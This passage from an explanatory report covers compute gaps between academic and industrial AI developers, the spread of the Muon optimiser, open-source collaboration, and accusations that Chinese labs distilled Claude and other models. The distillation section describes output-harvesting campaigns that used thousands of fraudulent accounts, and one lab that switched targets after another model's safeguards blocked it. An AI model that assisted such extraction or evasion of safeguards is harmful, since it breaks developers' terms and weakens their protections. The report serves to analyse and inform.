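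The divide was widest for large models that learn from unlabelled data, such as language models. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, companies alone produced 16 and universities alone produced one. The largest such model from an academic-led team, a protein model called ProtT5-XXL, used less than 1% of the compute of the largest industrial model. ProtT5-XXL's developers had access to supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

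Besiroglu and colleagues also found that academics were turning to models that companies had already trained. At NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, the number of papers studying Google's BERT language model and its close relatives rose from 20 in 2019 to 65 in 2021. The researchers expected universities to do a smaller share of the work of building and checking large models.

A mid-2022 survey of American AI researchers by Gelles and colleagues seems to contradict this. They found no meaningful difference between academia and industry in the chip-hours researchers had used on their most compute-intensive recent project. Academics were also not significantly more worried than industry researchers that a shortage of compute would limit their future contributions. When asked what they would do first with twice the budget, 52% of respondents said they would hire people, and only about a fifth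 said they would buy compute.

Both results can be true because a survey of researchers mostly covers ordinary projects, while a list of the largest models covers rare ones. Suppose that 99 of every 100 researchers in both academia and industry use 1,000 chip-hours each, while the remaining one uses 50,000 in academia and 50 million in industry (the figures are invented). The typical researcher would use the same amount of compute in both sectors, but companies would build all the largest models.

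Chip-hours can also hide differences between chips. Besiroglu and colleagues found that teams with industry members reported hardware in their NeurIPS papers about five times as powerful as other teams did, so an hour in a company may have provided far more computation. Researchers also adapt to the compute they have. One survey respondent was "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked", and someone who does that has less reason to worry about compute.

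The survey shows signs of the divide. Academics were more likely than company researchers to say that their need for compute had outgrown their access to it, and those who already used the most compute were the most worried group. The survey provides only limited evidence about the frontier, however. Gelles and colleagues drew on a list of about 31,000 researchers and received 533 full or partial replies, few of which can have come from people training the largest models. They also conducted the survey before the release of ChatGPT.

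### Cheap training and expensive research

Respondents to that survey expected algorithms to become more important. The share who strongly agreed that better algorithms had driven the past decade's progress was 31%, while 53% strongly agreed that they would drive the next decade's. For more compute, the share fell from 59% to 40%.

A December 2026 paper by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, fits this expectation. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* attributes recent gains mainly to algorithmic progress (Kaplan, 2026). Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

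Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. The improvement must have come mostly from what Anthropic did after pretraining. That work also uses compute, so the figures do not show that the gains came without additional compute.

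The claim covers only "most" models, so Anthropic's strongest may have used more than 10²⁶ operations, as the forum commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). The figure also may not apply to other labs. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its peers but cannot see their data, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

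A training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost roughly $140 million on H100 chips. This assumes that each chip achieves a fifth of its theoretical peak of about 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second, so that the run takes about 70 million chip-hours, and that each chip-hour costs $1.95. Anthropic's whole fleet at the end of 2025 could have completed the run in about two and a half days, while the volunteers with eight chips would need about 1,000 years. Discovery Loop could pay for eight such runs from its first funding round if it spent the money on nothing else.

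A neolab can therefore afford to train a model on this scale, but it first has to know how to do it. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025, enough for nearly 30 runs of that size. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research instead of final training runs, and it sees the same pattern at other labs.

Suppose a lab's final run costs $100 million (the figures are invented). To find the right method, the lab first runs 300 small experiments at $500,000 each and 20 larger ones at $10 million each. It then spends another $100 million on a full run that fails. By the time it has a working model, it has spent $550 million on compute, excluding salaries, and the successful run accounts for only 18% of that. A competitor who obtained the complete recipe would pay only for the final run, at $100 million.

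If a better algorithm then halves the cost of the final run, the competitor's bill falls to $50 million, while the lab has already paid for its experiments. Algorithmic progress can therefore make free-riding more attractive. As training gets cheaper, labs also have more reason to keep their methods secret, because publishing a recipe is riskier when forty companies can afford to use it than when only four can.

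Restraint may become harder for the same reason. BackslashN describes a proposal under which developers could safely publish algorithmic advances because governments would monitor every computing cluster large enough to use them. If dangerous training needs less compute than the proposal assumes, some of it could happen in unmonitored clusters.

### Why ideas need machines

A small team might hope to make up for its lack of compute with better ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, explains why this is difficult: researchers who cannot run experiments do not find out which of their ideas work. He uses a simple formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

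Software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

According to this formula, a team with as much research labour as a large lab but a thousandth of its compute would progress about 22 times more slowly. If the team also had only a hundredth of the labour, it would progress about 280 times more slowly. However, the exponents are a modelling choice, and the formula describes the work of a single lab. It leaves out what a team can learn from other people's publications, which may be most of what a small project knows.

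*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses methods that help little in small models and a great deal in large ones. One example is mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a network for each input. Davidson supposes, for illustration, that it makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A small project that tested such a method would see a gain of 10% and might drop it. If it published the idea anyway, a large lab could discover the much bigger gain and keep that result to itself.

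### How far money decides results

Among developers that can all afford frontier training, the richest is not always the most successful. Anthropic had about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's central estimates. By 31 October 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at about $81 billion a year, whereas *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put OpenAI's at just over $40 billion in August. Revenue is an imperfect measure of technical success, and the two companies account for sales through cloud partners differently, but the gap in revenue is large. SpaceXAI had so much compute that it could agree to rent Anthropic one entire data centre and part of another for as much as $15 billion a year.

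Developers with less money can also stay fairly close to the leaders. In Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is the strongest open-weight model on an index of cyber skills and matches the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Z.ai spent about an eleventh as much as Anthropic on research compute in 2025. This comparison covers only cyber skills and uses the previous year's spending, and Z.ai may have spent more since. Z.ai's accounts also leave out whatever it learned from other developers' work, so they understate the total cost of the research behind the model.

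Successful labs attract more money, so a comparison of budgets and results in 2026 will exaggerate how much the money contributed to their success. Anthropic spent only $433 million on compute in 2023, about a third of what Discovery Loop raised in its first round. Anthropic's models then attracted customers and investors, who paid for much of the compute it uses today.

None of this helps a group with eight chips train a frontier model. The group can still look for methods that need little computation, as many researchers do. In Gelles and colleagues' survey, 43% of respondents said they had not rejected any project for lack of compute in the previous two years. But the group usually needs someone else's machines to find out whether a new method works at full scale.

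## Tracing methods, software and model weights between developers

Muon, a method for training neural networks, started on a few rented chips in 2024. By 2026 companies were using it to train models with more than a trillion parameters. Outsiders can trace its spread between developers more easily than most borrowing in AI, because its inventors recorded their experiments in public and several of the companies named the inventors in technical reports.

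### A method from a speed contest

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a small language-model program called nanoGPT and challenged others to train it as simply and efficiently as possible (Simons Foundation, *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient*, 2026). Keller Jordan and several other researchers developed Muon while competing for the training-speed record. Jordan, Jin and colleagues report in *Muon* (2024) that it made training 1.35 times as fast as the previous record.

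Muon is an optimiser, the rule that decides how to change a network's weights after each batch of training text. The usual choice was AdamW, which adjusts each weight separately. Muon treats the weights of a layer as a matrix, a table of numbers, and works in four steps:

1. Calculate the gradient, which shows how each weight should change to reduce the error.
2. Add it to a running total of earlier gradients, so that one odd batch does not set the direction.
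3. Even out the result, so that a few strong directions of change no longer drown out the weak ones.
4. Move the weights a small distance in the resulting direction.

The third step is the distinctive one. An exact calculation would be too slow, so Muon approximates it. It first scales the matrix so that no direction has a strength above 1. It then replaces every strength *x* with

3.4445*x* − 4.7750*x*³ + 2.0315*x*⁵

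and repeats this five times. Two directions that start with strengths of 0.995 and 0.1 end at about 0.70 and 0.71, so the weaker one now has as much influence as the stronger. Jordan and colleagues speculate that such weak directions matter for learning despite their size.

The repetitions add little arithmetic. The overhead is at most *Tm*/*B*, where *T* is the number of repetitions, *m* the width of the model and *B* the number of tokens (word fragments) in a batch. For Meta's Llama 405B, this maximum would be 5 × 16,384 / 16 million, or about 0.5%. Jordan could work this out because Meta had published the width and the batch size, so the project was already using information shared by a large lab.

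In one test, the group trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to match OpenAI's old GPT-2 XL on a standard benchmark. Training took 10 hours on eight H100s with Muon and 13.3 hours with AdamW. At $1.95 per chip-hour, the runs cost $156 and $207. Yuchen Jin, a contributor, supplied most of the project's chip time. Jordan left open whether Muon would work above 20 billion parameters or across a large cluster, since testing that costs far more.

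### The companies that adopted Muon

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, paid for the larger test that Muon's inventors could not afford. In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that Muon needed two changes at scale: weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, and careful adjustment of the size of each update. With these changes, Muon was about twice as compute-efficient as AdamW in their experiments. Moonshot then released its code for running Muon across many chips, and Liu and colleagues published trained models and checkpoints from partway through training.

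Other developers followed. A post on the PyTorch website lists several of them, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) sets out DeepSeek's version in full.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Change to Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 1 trillion | Adds a step that keeps attention scores from growing out of control |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai | 744 billion | Evens out some of the weights separately for each attention head |
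| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | 1.6 trillion | Uses ten repetitions in two stages instead of five |

DeepSeek's report credits Jordan, and its coefficients confirm that DeepSeek drew on his work. The first eight repetitions use his three coefficients to the fourth decimal place. He found them by an ad hoc search, so another team would hardly have arrived at the same values by chance. The last two repetitions use 2, −1.5 and 0.5, which raise a strength of 0.70 to 0.97 and then to 1.00. Jordan's post gives this set as a simple baseline, but such round numbers would be weak evidence on their own that DeepSeek took them from him.

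Moonshot also had some luck, according to *Dion3* (2026). Muon's third step needs a whole matrix at once, but large training runs split matrices among many chips. Earlier versions of PyTorch and of Megatron-LM, Nvidia's training software, happened to divide the data in a way that left most matrices intact. Kimi's design also kept most of its matrices small. Later versions divide the data differently, which makes Muon harder for others to use at the same scale.

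Chip and software suppliers have since made Muon easier to adopt. Nvidia supports it in its training software. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), Muon matched or beat AdamW on two Nvidia designs with 30 billion and 72 billion parameters, although one component trained better with AdamW. Those tests used up to about 5 × 10²² operations, a two-thousandth of the 10²⁶ that Kaplan gives as an upper bound for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Muon is now also in the PyTorch library. The PyTorch documentation lists Jordan's way of scaling the updates as the default, with Moonshot's and another by Jeremy Bernstein, a Muon contributor, as alternatives. Anyone with eight chips can therefore use Moonshot's improvement as easily as the original.

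### What the inventors received

Jordan's group received public credit, and Jordan is now a researcher at OpenAI. Muon may have helped Jordan get the job, but the job does not show that OpenAI trains its models with Muon.

The savings went to developers outside the group. If a company uses Muon to halve the compute for a $10 million training run, it saves $5 million, about 32,000 times the cost of the group's test of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, although the whole project cost more than that one test.

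The volunteers kept going even as large developers took up Muon. The researcher who writes as varunneal says the record time in the speed contest fell from 45 minutes to about 2.2 minutes over that period, partly through further improvements to the optimiser. The contestants apparently cared about the record, their reputations or the problem itself. The hypothetical volunteer group described at the start gave up after losing $200,000, but a contest whose entrants can test an idea in minutes is much cheaper to keep going.

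Moonshot is a poor example of a free-rider because it published a good deal in return. A company that used Muon to save millions and published nothing would be a better example.

### Two borrowings with less certain origins

DeepSeek's report also credits rotary position embedding (RoPE) to Jianlin Su and colleagues. A language model needs a record of word order. RoPE provides this by rotating pairs of numbers in each word's representation by an angle proportional to the word's position. At 10 degrees per position, a pair rotates 50 degrees for the fifth word and 30 for the third, a difference of 20. The difference is also 20 degrees for words 105 and 103, so the calculation reflects how far apart two words are, wherever they are in the text. DeepSeek applies RoPE to 64 of the numbers in each representation. It then rotates the output back, because its design would otherwise leave absolute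 positions in the result.

Su received credit from a competitor and now works at Moonshot, which trains very large models. He also submitted Moonshot's Muon report for publication. It is unclear how far the credit led to the job, but his case shows that knowledge also moves between developers when people change employers, and citations do not record this.

The attention sink is harder to trace. A model normally divides its attention among earlier words so that the shares add up to 100%, even when none of the words is relevant. If two words have scores of 3 and 1, they get 75% and 25%. A sink adds an extra number to the total, so with a sink of 4, the words get 37.5% and 12.5%, and the other half is assigned to no word. DeepSeek cites a 2024 paper by Xiao and colleagues and a 2025 publication by OpenAI. A reader cannot tell from these citations whether DeepSeek learned the method from the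 original researchers, from a large lab that had adopted it, or from both.

### From Google's transformer to shared software

Methods also pass from large labs to smaller developers. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google published the transformer, the design behind most large language models, in 2017, and developers of every size have built on it since. Muon, an optimiser from an independent group, simplifies Shampoo, which Google researchers published in 2018. Without its running averages, Shampoo produces much the same evened-out update as Muon, but more slowly. Vaswani later started a company, Essential AI, which tested Muon and found it especially good for training with large batches.

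Software needs constant upkeep, so it matters who maintains it. In *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-Hosted Open Source Software Projects*, Osborne, Ye and colleagues (2024) examined three widely used AI libraries: Meta's PyTorch, Google's TensorFlow and Hugging Face's Transformers (Hugging Face runs the main website for sharing models). They collected the record of code changes up to 12 September 2022, just before Meta handed PyTorch to a foundation. They removed automated accounts, identified contributors' employers from email addresses, profiles and web searches, and interviewed ten developers from companies other than the three hosts.

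| Library | Host company | Host's share of commits | Host's share of lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Meta | 84% | 84% |
| TensorFlow | Google | 85% | 34% |
| Transformers | Hugging Face | 91% | 94% |

A commit is one saved change to the code, and it can contain a single line or thousands. The hosts made most of the commits to all three libraries, much as the theory of alliances predicts for the member with the most at stake. But outsiders wrote most of the lines in TensorFlow, though a long contribution isn't necessarily a valuable one.

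The outside contributors were often large companies. Nvidia, Intel, AMD and Google contributed heavily to PyTorch, and Nvidia, Intel and IBM to TensorFlow. One interviewee's team worked on PyTorch mainly to make it run well on their employer's chips. Selected companies also met privately with the PyTorch maintainers to exchange plans, and volunteers could not attend. Small projects appear in this evidence mostly as users. However, Osborne and colleagues excluded contributors with fewer than five commits from much of the analysis, and commit counts do not include work such as reporting faults or answering questions.

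Meta had its own reasons to fund PyTorch, which its rivals could also use. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told shareholders that PyTorch's popularity was valuable because it made outside research easier for Meta to adopt. Free software can therefore help a large lab gain more from small projects that use it, because the lab's engineers can run those projects' work immediately.

Osborne studied 43 software donations by reading the companies' proposals and announcements, surveying maintainers of 16 projects, and interviewing ten maintainers and two foundation employees. All 16 survey respondents considered attracting new contributors an important reason to donate. Fourteen wanted wider adoption, 13 wanted neutral governance and 10 hoped to influence industry standards.

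Individual employees mattered more than one would expect if companies simply maximised profit. Six respondents said developers had driven the decision, and seven said managers had. Some wanted to give something back to the open software their work relied on, and one wanted to save a project before leaving the company. The norm of sharing seems to depend partly on the people who write the code, which makes it vulnerable when they leave or managers overrule them.

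New contributors also make work for maintainers, who described rejecting poor code and spending time training newcomers. These accounts come from a small group of people who volunteered for the study, and Osborne was a contractor for the foundation that received the donations. Maintainers of other projects claimed that Meta had donated PyTorch to destroy TensorFlow, but they were speculating, as no PyTorch maintainer answered the questionnaire.

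### Who improves a released model

A developer can attach conditions when it releases a model's weights. Under Meta's licence for LLaMA 2, any company with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission to use the model. In the theory of sharing, a lab that publishes openly has to consider the loss from its most dangerous reader. The licence partly solved this problem by letting small projects use the model while Meta kept some control over its largest competitors. The head of the Open Source Initiative objected that a model with such restrictions was not open source.

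*A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects on four continents, including projects run by volunteer groups, research institutes, start-ups and large companies. Participation was usually narrow while a developer was building a model and widened after release, when outsiders could adapt and test the model without paying for the original training. The developers collaborated on models, data, software, evaluation and compute. Their motives ranged from open science to better support for neglected languages.

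A few projects invited outsiders to contribute from the start. BigScience brought together more than 1,000 contributors from 250 organisations to build the model BLOOM. Hugging Face coordinated the work and the French government subsidised time on a supercomputer, so even this broad collaboration needed a backer to provide computing power.

Linåker and colleagues also review earlier research on Hugging Face, which hosts almost two million models. About 1% of the models account for 99% of downloads. Users move quickly from one new release to the next, and many of those who write to developers want documentation or support. This casts doubt on Habibi's assumption that every producer who uses an open model also improves it for the others. Linåker and colleagues cannot measure the shortfall in contributions from their interviews, because they spoke to people who build models and not to those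 who only download them.

### American companies and Chinese weights

By 2026, companies much richer than the typical small project were relying on released weights, often from China. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) describes a report that the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published in November 2026. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, a tool for writing code. Companies choose the Chinese models for their low cost, good performance and ease of customisation. The chairmen regard this reliance as a security risk that could take years to undo. They want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and want the United States to strengthen its own open models. They were arguing for restrictions, so their examples are weak evidence of how common the practice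 is.

Several American start-ups, including Arcee AI, Reflection AI and Poolside, are trying to supply an alternative to Chinese models. PYMNTS's *AI Startups Try to Counter Chinese Models as VC Interest Wanes* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal article, reports that companies with rising AI bills want such models but venture capitalists show little enthusiasm. Arcee's chief executive, Mark McQuade, said that "every tier-one VC pretty much said no". Poolside's co-chief executive, Jason Warner, who has a commercial interest in the matter, sees vast demand for a capable American open model.

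McQuade's experience is that of only one company, but it fits Habibi's model, in which good free AI models discourage small companies from building better ones. Investors may simply prefer companies that keep their models closed. If so, a government that wants an American alternative may have to pay for some of it, because the customers who would benefit can wait for someone else to pay.

Buying American weights would reduce reliance on a Chinese supplier but may not bring much independence, because developers in the two countries still exchange methods. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) cites both Jordan's work on Muon and Moonshot's Kimi K2. These citations do not prove that Arcee used either in training, but they show that a company competing with Chinese models was reading Chinese research.

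### Dependence and permission

A company that downloads open weights under their licence has permission to use them. It may still be free-riding if it benefits from the release and contributes nothing to later ones, although a developer that releases a model to win users may accept this. Dependence is a separate matter, concerning what would happen to the company if the releases stopped.

Suppose a start-up with $2 million builds its product on a free model that cost $50 million to train (both figures are invented), and the developer then keeps its next model closed. The start-up still has its copy but cannot afford to train a successor, and within a year or two its competitors may have something much better. Moonshot is in a safer position with Muon. If Jordan and colleagues had stopped publishing in 2025, Moonshot could have kept using and improving the method, because it understood how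 Muon worked and had the chips to experiment.

Free-riding and dependence can therefore occur separately. A closed lab that used Muon in secret would be free-riding without being dependent. The start-up would still depend on the next model even if it avoided free-riding by paying a fair fee or publishing all its improvements. Its dependence is close to the lockout that Cohen and Levinthal describe, because a company that only adapts other people's models may never learn to train its own.

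Software users have faced the same worry. Clients of the consulting firm that created Kedro, a data-science tool among the 43 donations, asked what would happen if the tool's team disappeared. One maintainer thought this pressure was the only reason senior managers had agreed to release the code. Donating a project to a foundation offers further protection, since no single company then controls it. When Osborne wrote in 2024, companies had released models but had not transferred any to a neutral foundation. This may be partly because someone has to fund each new training run in full, while many people can share the work of repairing a program.

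### What the traces leave out

The evidence is skewed towards developers that disclose what they borrow. *On MUON optimization* (Do, Dereich and Jentzen, 2026) reports that Muon and its variants are much more common than AdamW among the highest-scoring models whose optimiser is public, but this comparison excludes every lab that keeps its optimiser secret. Moonshot and DeepSeek look like heavy borrowers partly because they name their sources, while a closed lab that uses the same methods can look entirely self-sufficient. Counting citations would therefore put open developers, which already give their work away, at a further disadvantage for disclosing what they borrow.

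Similar ideas do not prove copying. David Carlson and colleagues trained networks with evened-out updates in 2015, and Mark Tuddenham and colleagues proposed a method close to Muon in 2022. Jordan's post did not discuss Carlson's work until July 2025, seven months after Muon's publication. The post describes a different route to Muon, through Shampoo and Bernstein's analysis of it, though someone comparing the papers might have suspected unacknowledged borrowing. Tuddenham's paper was easy to overlook because its method had performed worse than a well-tuned older optimiser in the paper's own tests.

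Adaptations are also hard to trace. Vlado Boza, another contributor to Muon, found that it works better when applied to three groups of attention weights separately than to all of them together. Z.ai later divided some attention weights by head. Its engineers may have extended Boza's idea or solved their own problem independently. Identical coefficients, copied code and identical weights are much stronger evidence of borrowing than similar ideas, but a developer can usually borrow an idea without leaving such evidence.

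Muon is also an exceptional success. The mathematician Michael Crawshaw describes the many would-be replacements for Adam, the optimiser from which AdamW derives, as a "giant graveyard of algorithms that nobody uses". Tracing only the methods that large developers adopted overstates how useful small projects usually are to them, and hides the labs' spending on ideas that failed. Jordan complains that small labs lose time, money and morale trying to reproduce methods that don't live up to their papers. A large lab that has already tested such a method could spare them this by publishing the failure.

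## Reports of copying through model outputs

A developer can learn from a closed model without seeing any paper, code or weights by asking it questions and training on the answers. During 2026, American labs and government agencies accused eight Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale without permission. None of the eight is a small project. Some are start-ups that are small only compared with OpenAI or Anthropic, and two, Alibaba and Xiaomi, are very large companies.

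### Learning from a teacher's answers

In the original method, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, a "student" model learns to match all the probabilities that a larger "teacher" assigns to the possible outputs. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2% (the figures are invented). If *q* is the student's own probability for each word, training reduces

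−(0.90 log *q*(Canberra) + 0.08 log *q*(Sydney) + 0.02 log *q*(Melbourne))

which is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. An outsider usually sees only the word that the teacher picks, so training reduces −log *q* for that word alone. Averaged over a very large number of samples the two methods have the same target, but each sample carries much less information.

Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal what the original distillation method needs. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, therefore prefers to call what outsiders do "training on synthetic data", though the name "distillation" has stuck. A student model can still learn a good deal from generated text. If the teacher model writes out its reasoning, the student can learn the steps as well as the answer.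 The teacher can also grade the student's work or write exercises for it.

How much gets through depends on the size of the student. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples from its own R1 model, or roughly 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares their scores on two mathematics tests (AIME and MATH) and a test of advanced science (GPQA):

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
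|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Large student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Medium student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Small student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The medium student scores nearly as high as the teacher on MATH but almost a third lower on GPQA. Testing it only on MATH would make the copy seem much better than it is.

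Distillation also cannot replace reinforcement learning, in which a model must make its own attempts at problems and an automatic check rewards those that succeed. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) argues that this stage produces the real jumps in ability, and that copied reasoning mostly gives it a better starting point. DeepSeek had already trained a version of R1 without any copied reasoning, though less efficiently. Beren works at Zyphra, a small lab that also distils from other models, so he has practical experience of the method and a reason to play it down.

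### Sixteen million exchanges with Claude

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its Claude models. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the three companies had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of Anthropic's terms of service and its rule against selling Claude in China.

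| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic says it was after | Rough cost at list price |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, censor-proof replies on political topics | $20,000 to $90,000 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of tools and computers, vision | $0.5 million to $2.1 million |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools | $2 million to $8.1 million |

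The costs are estimates based on Lambert's assumption of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, or 150 to 400 billion tokens in total, and Anthropic's list prices at the time of $15 per million output tokens for Claude Sonnet and $25 for Claude Opus. They include every token at the output price, although input is cheaper. The real bill may have been much lower. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, reports that resellers offer Claude to users in China at 70% to 90% below the official price.

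The top of the range, about $10 million for all three companies, is a quarter of one percent of the $4.1 billion that Anthropic spent on research compute in 2025. Going by Epoch AI's comparison of MiniMax and Anthropic, MiniMax's share is between 1% and 4% of its own research compute spending for that year. These comparisons make distillation look somewhat cheaper than it is. The $4.1 billion also paid for work unrelated to the copied skills, and a company that buys the answers still has to select them, train on them and test the result. Lambert notes that text from a given teacher model sometimes makes the student model worse for no obvious reason. Still, the buyer doesn't have to pay for the experiments that failed while the teacher was being developed.

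Anthropic's later figures are far higher. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, attributes campaigns to seven Chinese companies. It gives counts for five of them, over periods of different lengths:

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
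| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

If Alibaba's exchanges were the same length and billed at the Opus price, they would have cost $38 million to $94 million. But an exchange isn't always a training example. Anthropic says Zhipu used most of its exchanges over one ten-day stretch to clean up text it had already collected.

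Distillation may help explain how Zhipu's GLM-5.3 came close to the best closed models on cyber skills with a much smaller research budget. Anthropic says that before the release, Zhipu gave up on distilling Anthropic's Fable because of its safeguards and distilled cyber skills from another American lab's top model instead.

### Whose word it is

Nearly all of this information comes from Anthropic, the accuser. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from technical records, and that other firms confirmed some of the findings. It has published counts and descriptions but not the records, so outsiders can't easily check how it matched accounts to companies. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and it cites the campaigns as a reason to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips.

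Others have made similar accusations. On 8 September the American agencies NSA, FBI and CISA (which handles cybersecurity) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of model distillation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). They said that Chinese firms had targeted Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reports that OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation three weeks later. Having several accusers makes the claims more credible, though it is unclear how far the agencies relied on what the companies had told them.

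Researchers can guess which models learned from which without the labs' records, by comparing the words and phrases each model overuses. Epoch AI says such comparisons could suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini, but it isn't sure how much weight they deserve.

The accused companies have said little, which is not evidence for or against the claims. None of the first three had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared, and Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026) reports that Alibaba did not reply to a Chinese state newspaper. China's commerce ministry called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound". The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*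 (2026) reports that in July, after the Trump administration accused Moonshot of building its flagship model with Anthropic's technology, China insisted that its AI industry had advanced independently. Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) reports that some researchers outside the government also saw no evidence for the July claim, and that some pointed to the model's own technical innovations.

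Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, told Chen and Zhang that the accusations were an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Three months later, Anthropic added SenseTime to its list of distillers.

### The labs' own training data

Many people who read Anthropic's complaint in February replied that the company had done much the same thing. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, notes that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, to authors who had accused it of downloading the books from pirate libraries. Anthropic also faced a case over text taken from Reddit.

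Beren extends the comparison to human experts. American labs pay data companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor to have experts solve problems and write down their reasoning, which he sees as distilling from people, much as Chinese labs distil from American models. The experts agreed to the work and were paid for it, which weakens the parallel, and it fits the authors and the Reddit users better.

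This makes it harder for Anthropic to appeal to a shared norm against taking other people's work, since people in the experiments on cooperation gave more when their partners had given first. It doesn't show that the Chinese companies behaved well. A reader commented under Lambert's article that Chinese developers tend to publish their methods and models, which Anthropic's engineers are free to use. Moonshot's improvements to Muon are an example. Anyone working out who owes whom would have to count these contributions too, and nobody has a way to measure their value.

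### How much of the gap distillation explains

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023 on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities. The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Both gaps are small for companies that have perhaps a tenth of the leaders' compute.

Anthropic said in February that the rapid progress of these labs depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Lambert thinks the effect varied by company. He expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to make a negligible difference to its next model. He thinks the other two companies collected enough text to matter, given that Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens at the comparable stage of training and could reasonably have used ten times as many. But he doubts that distillation was crucial,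 or that anyone could easily measure how many months it saved.

Epoch AI has made the most careful independent attempt to identify which advantages help a developer with little compute more than one with a lot. An advantage that helps both equally leaves a tenfold gap unchanged. New algorithms don't favour the smaller developer, since richer labs can run more experiments and hire more of the best researchers. Neither does copying published or rumoured methods, because the rich labs also copy. Distillation does, because the leader has no stronger outside model to learn from.

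The size of the advantage is much less certain. Olmo 3, whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training tokens. Epoch AI treats that saving as an upper bound on distillation's effect because other improvements contributed. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, yet people comparing their answers preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time. The small models do a good deal worse on other tests, especially tests of factual recall. Epoch AI's "weak" guess is that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it.

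If "several times" means three, a tenfold gap shrinks to a little over threefold, which is roughly half the distance on a logarithmic scale. That could determine whether a project is a credible competitor. For the volunteer group whose compute bill is 290,000 times smaller than Anthropic's, the same factor of three would leave a gap of nearly 100,000 times.

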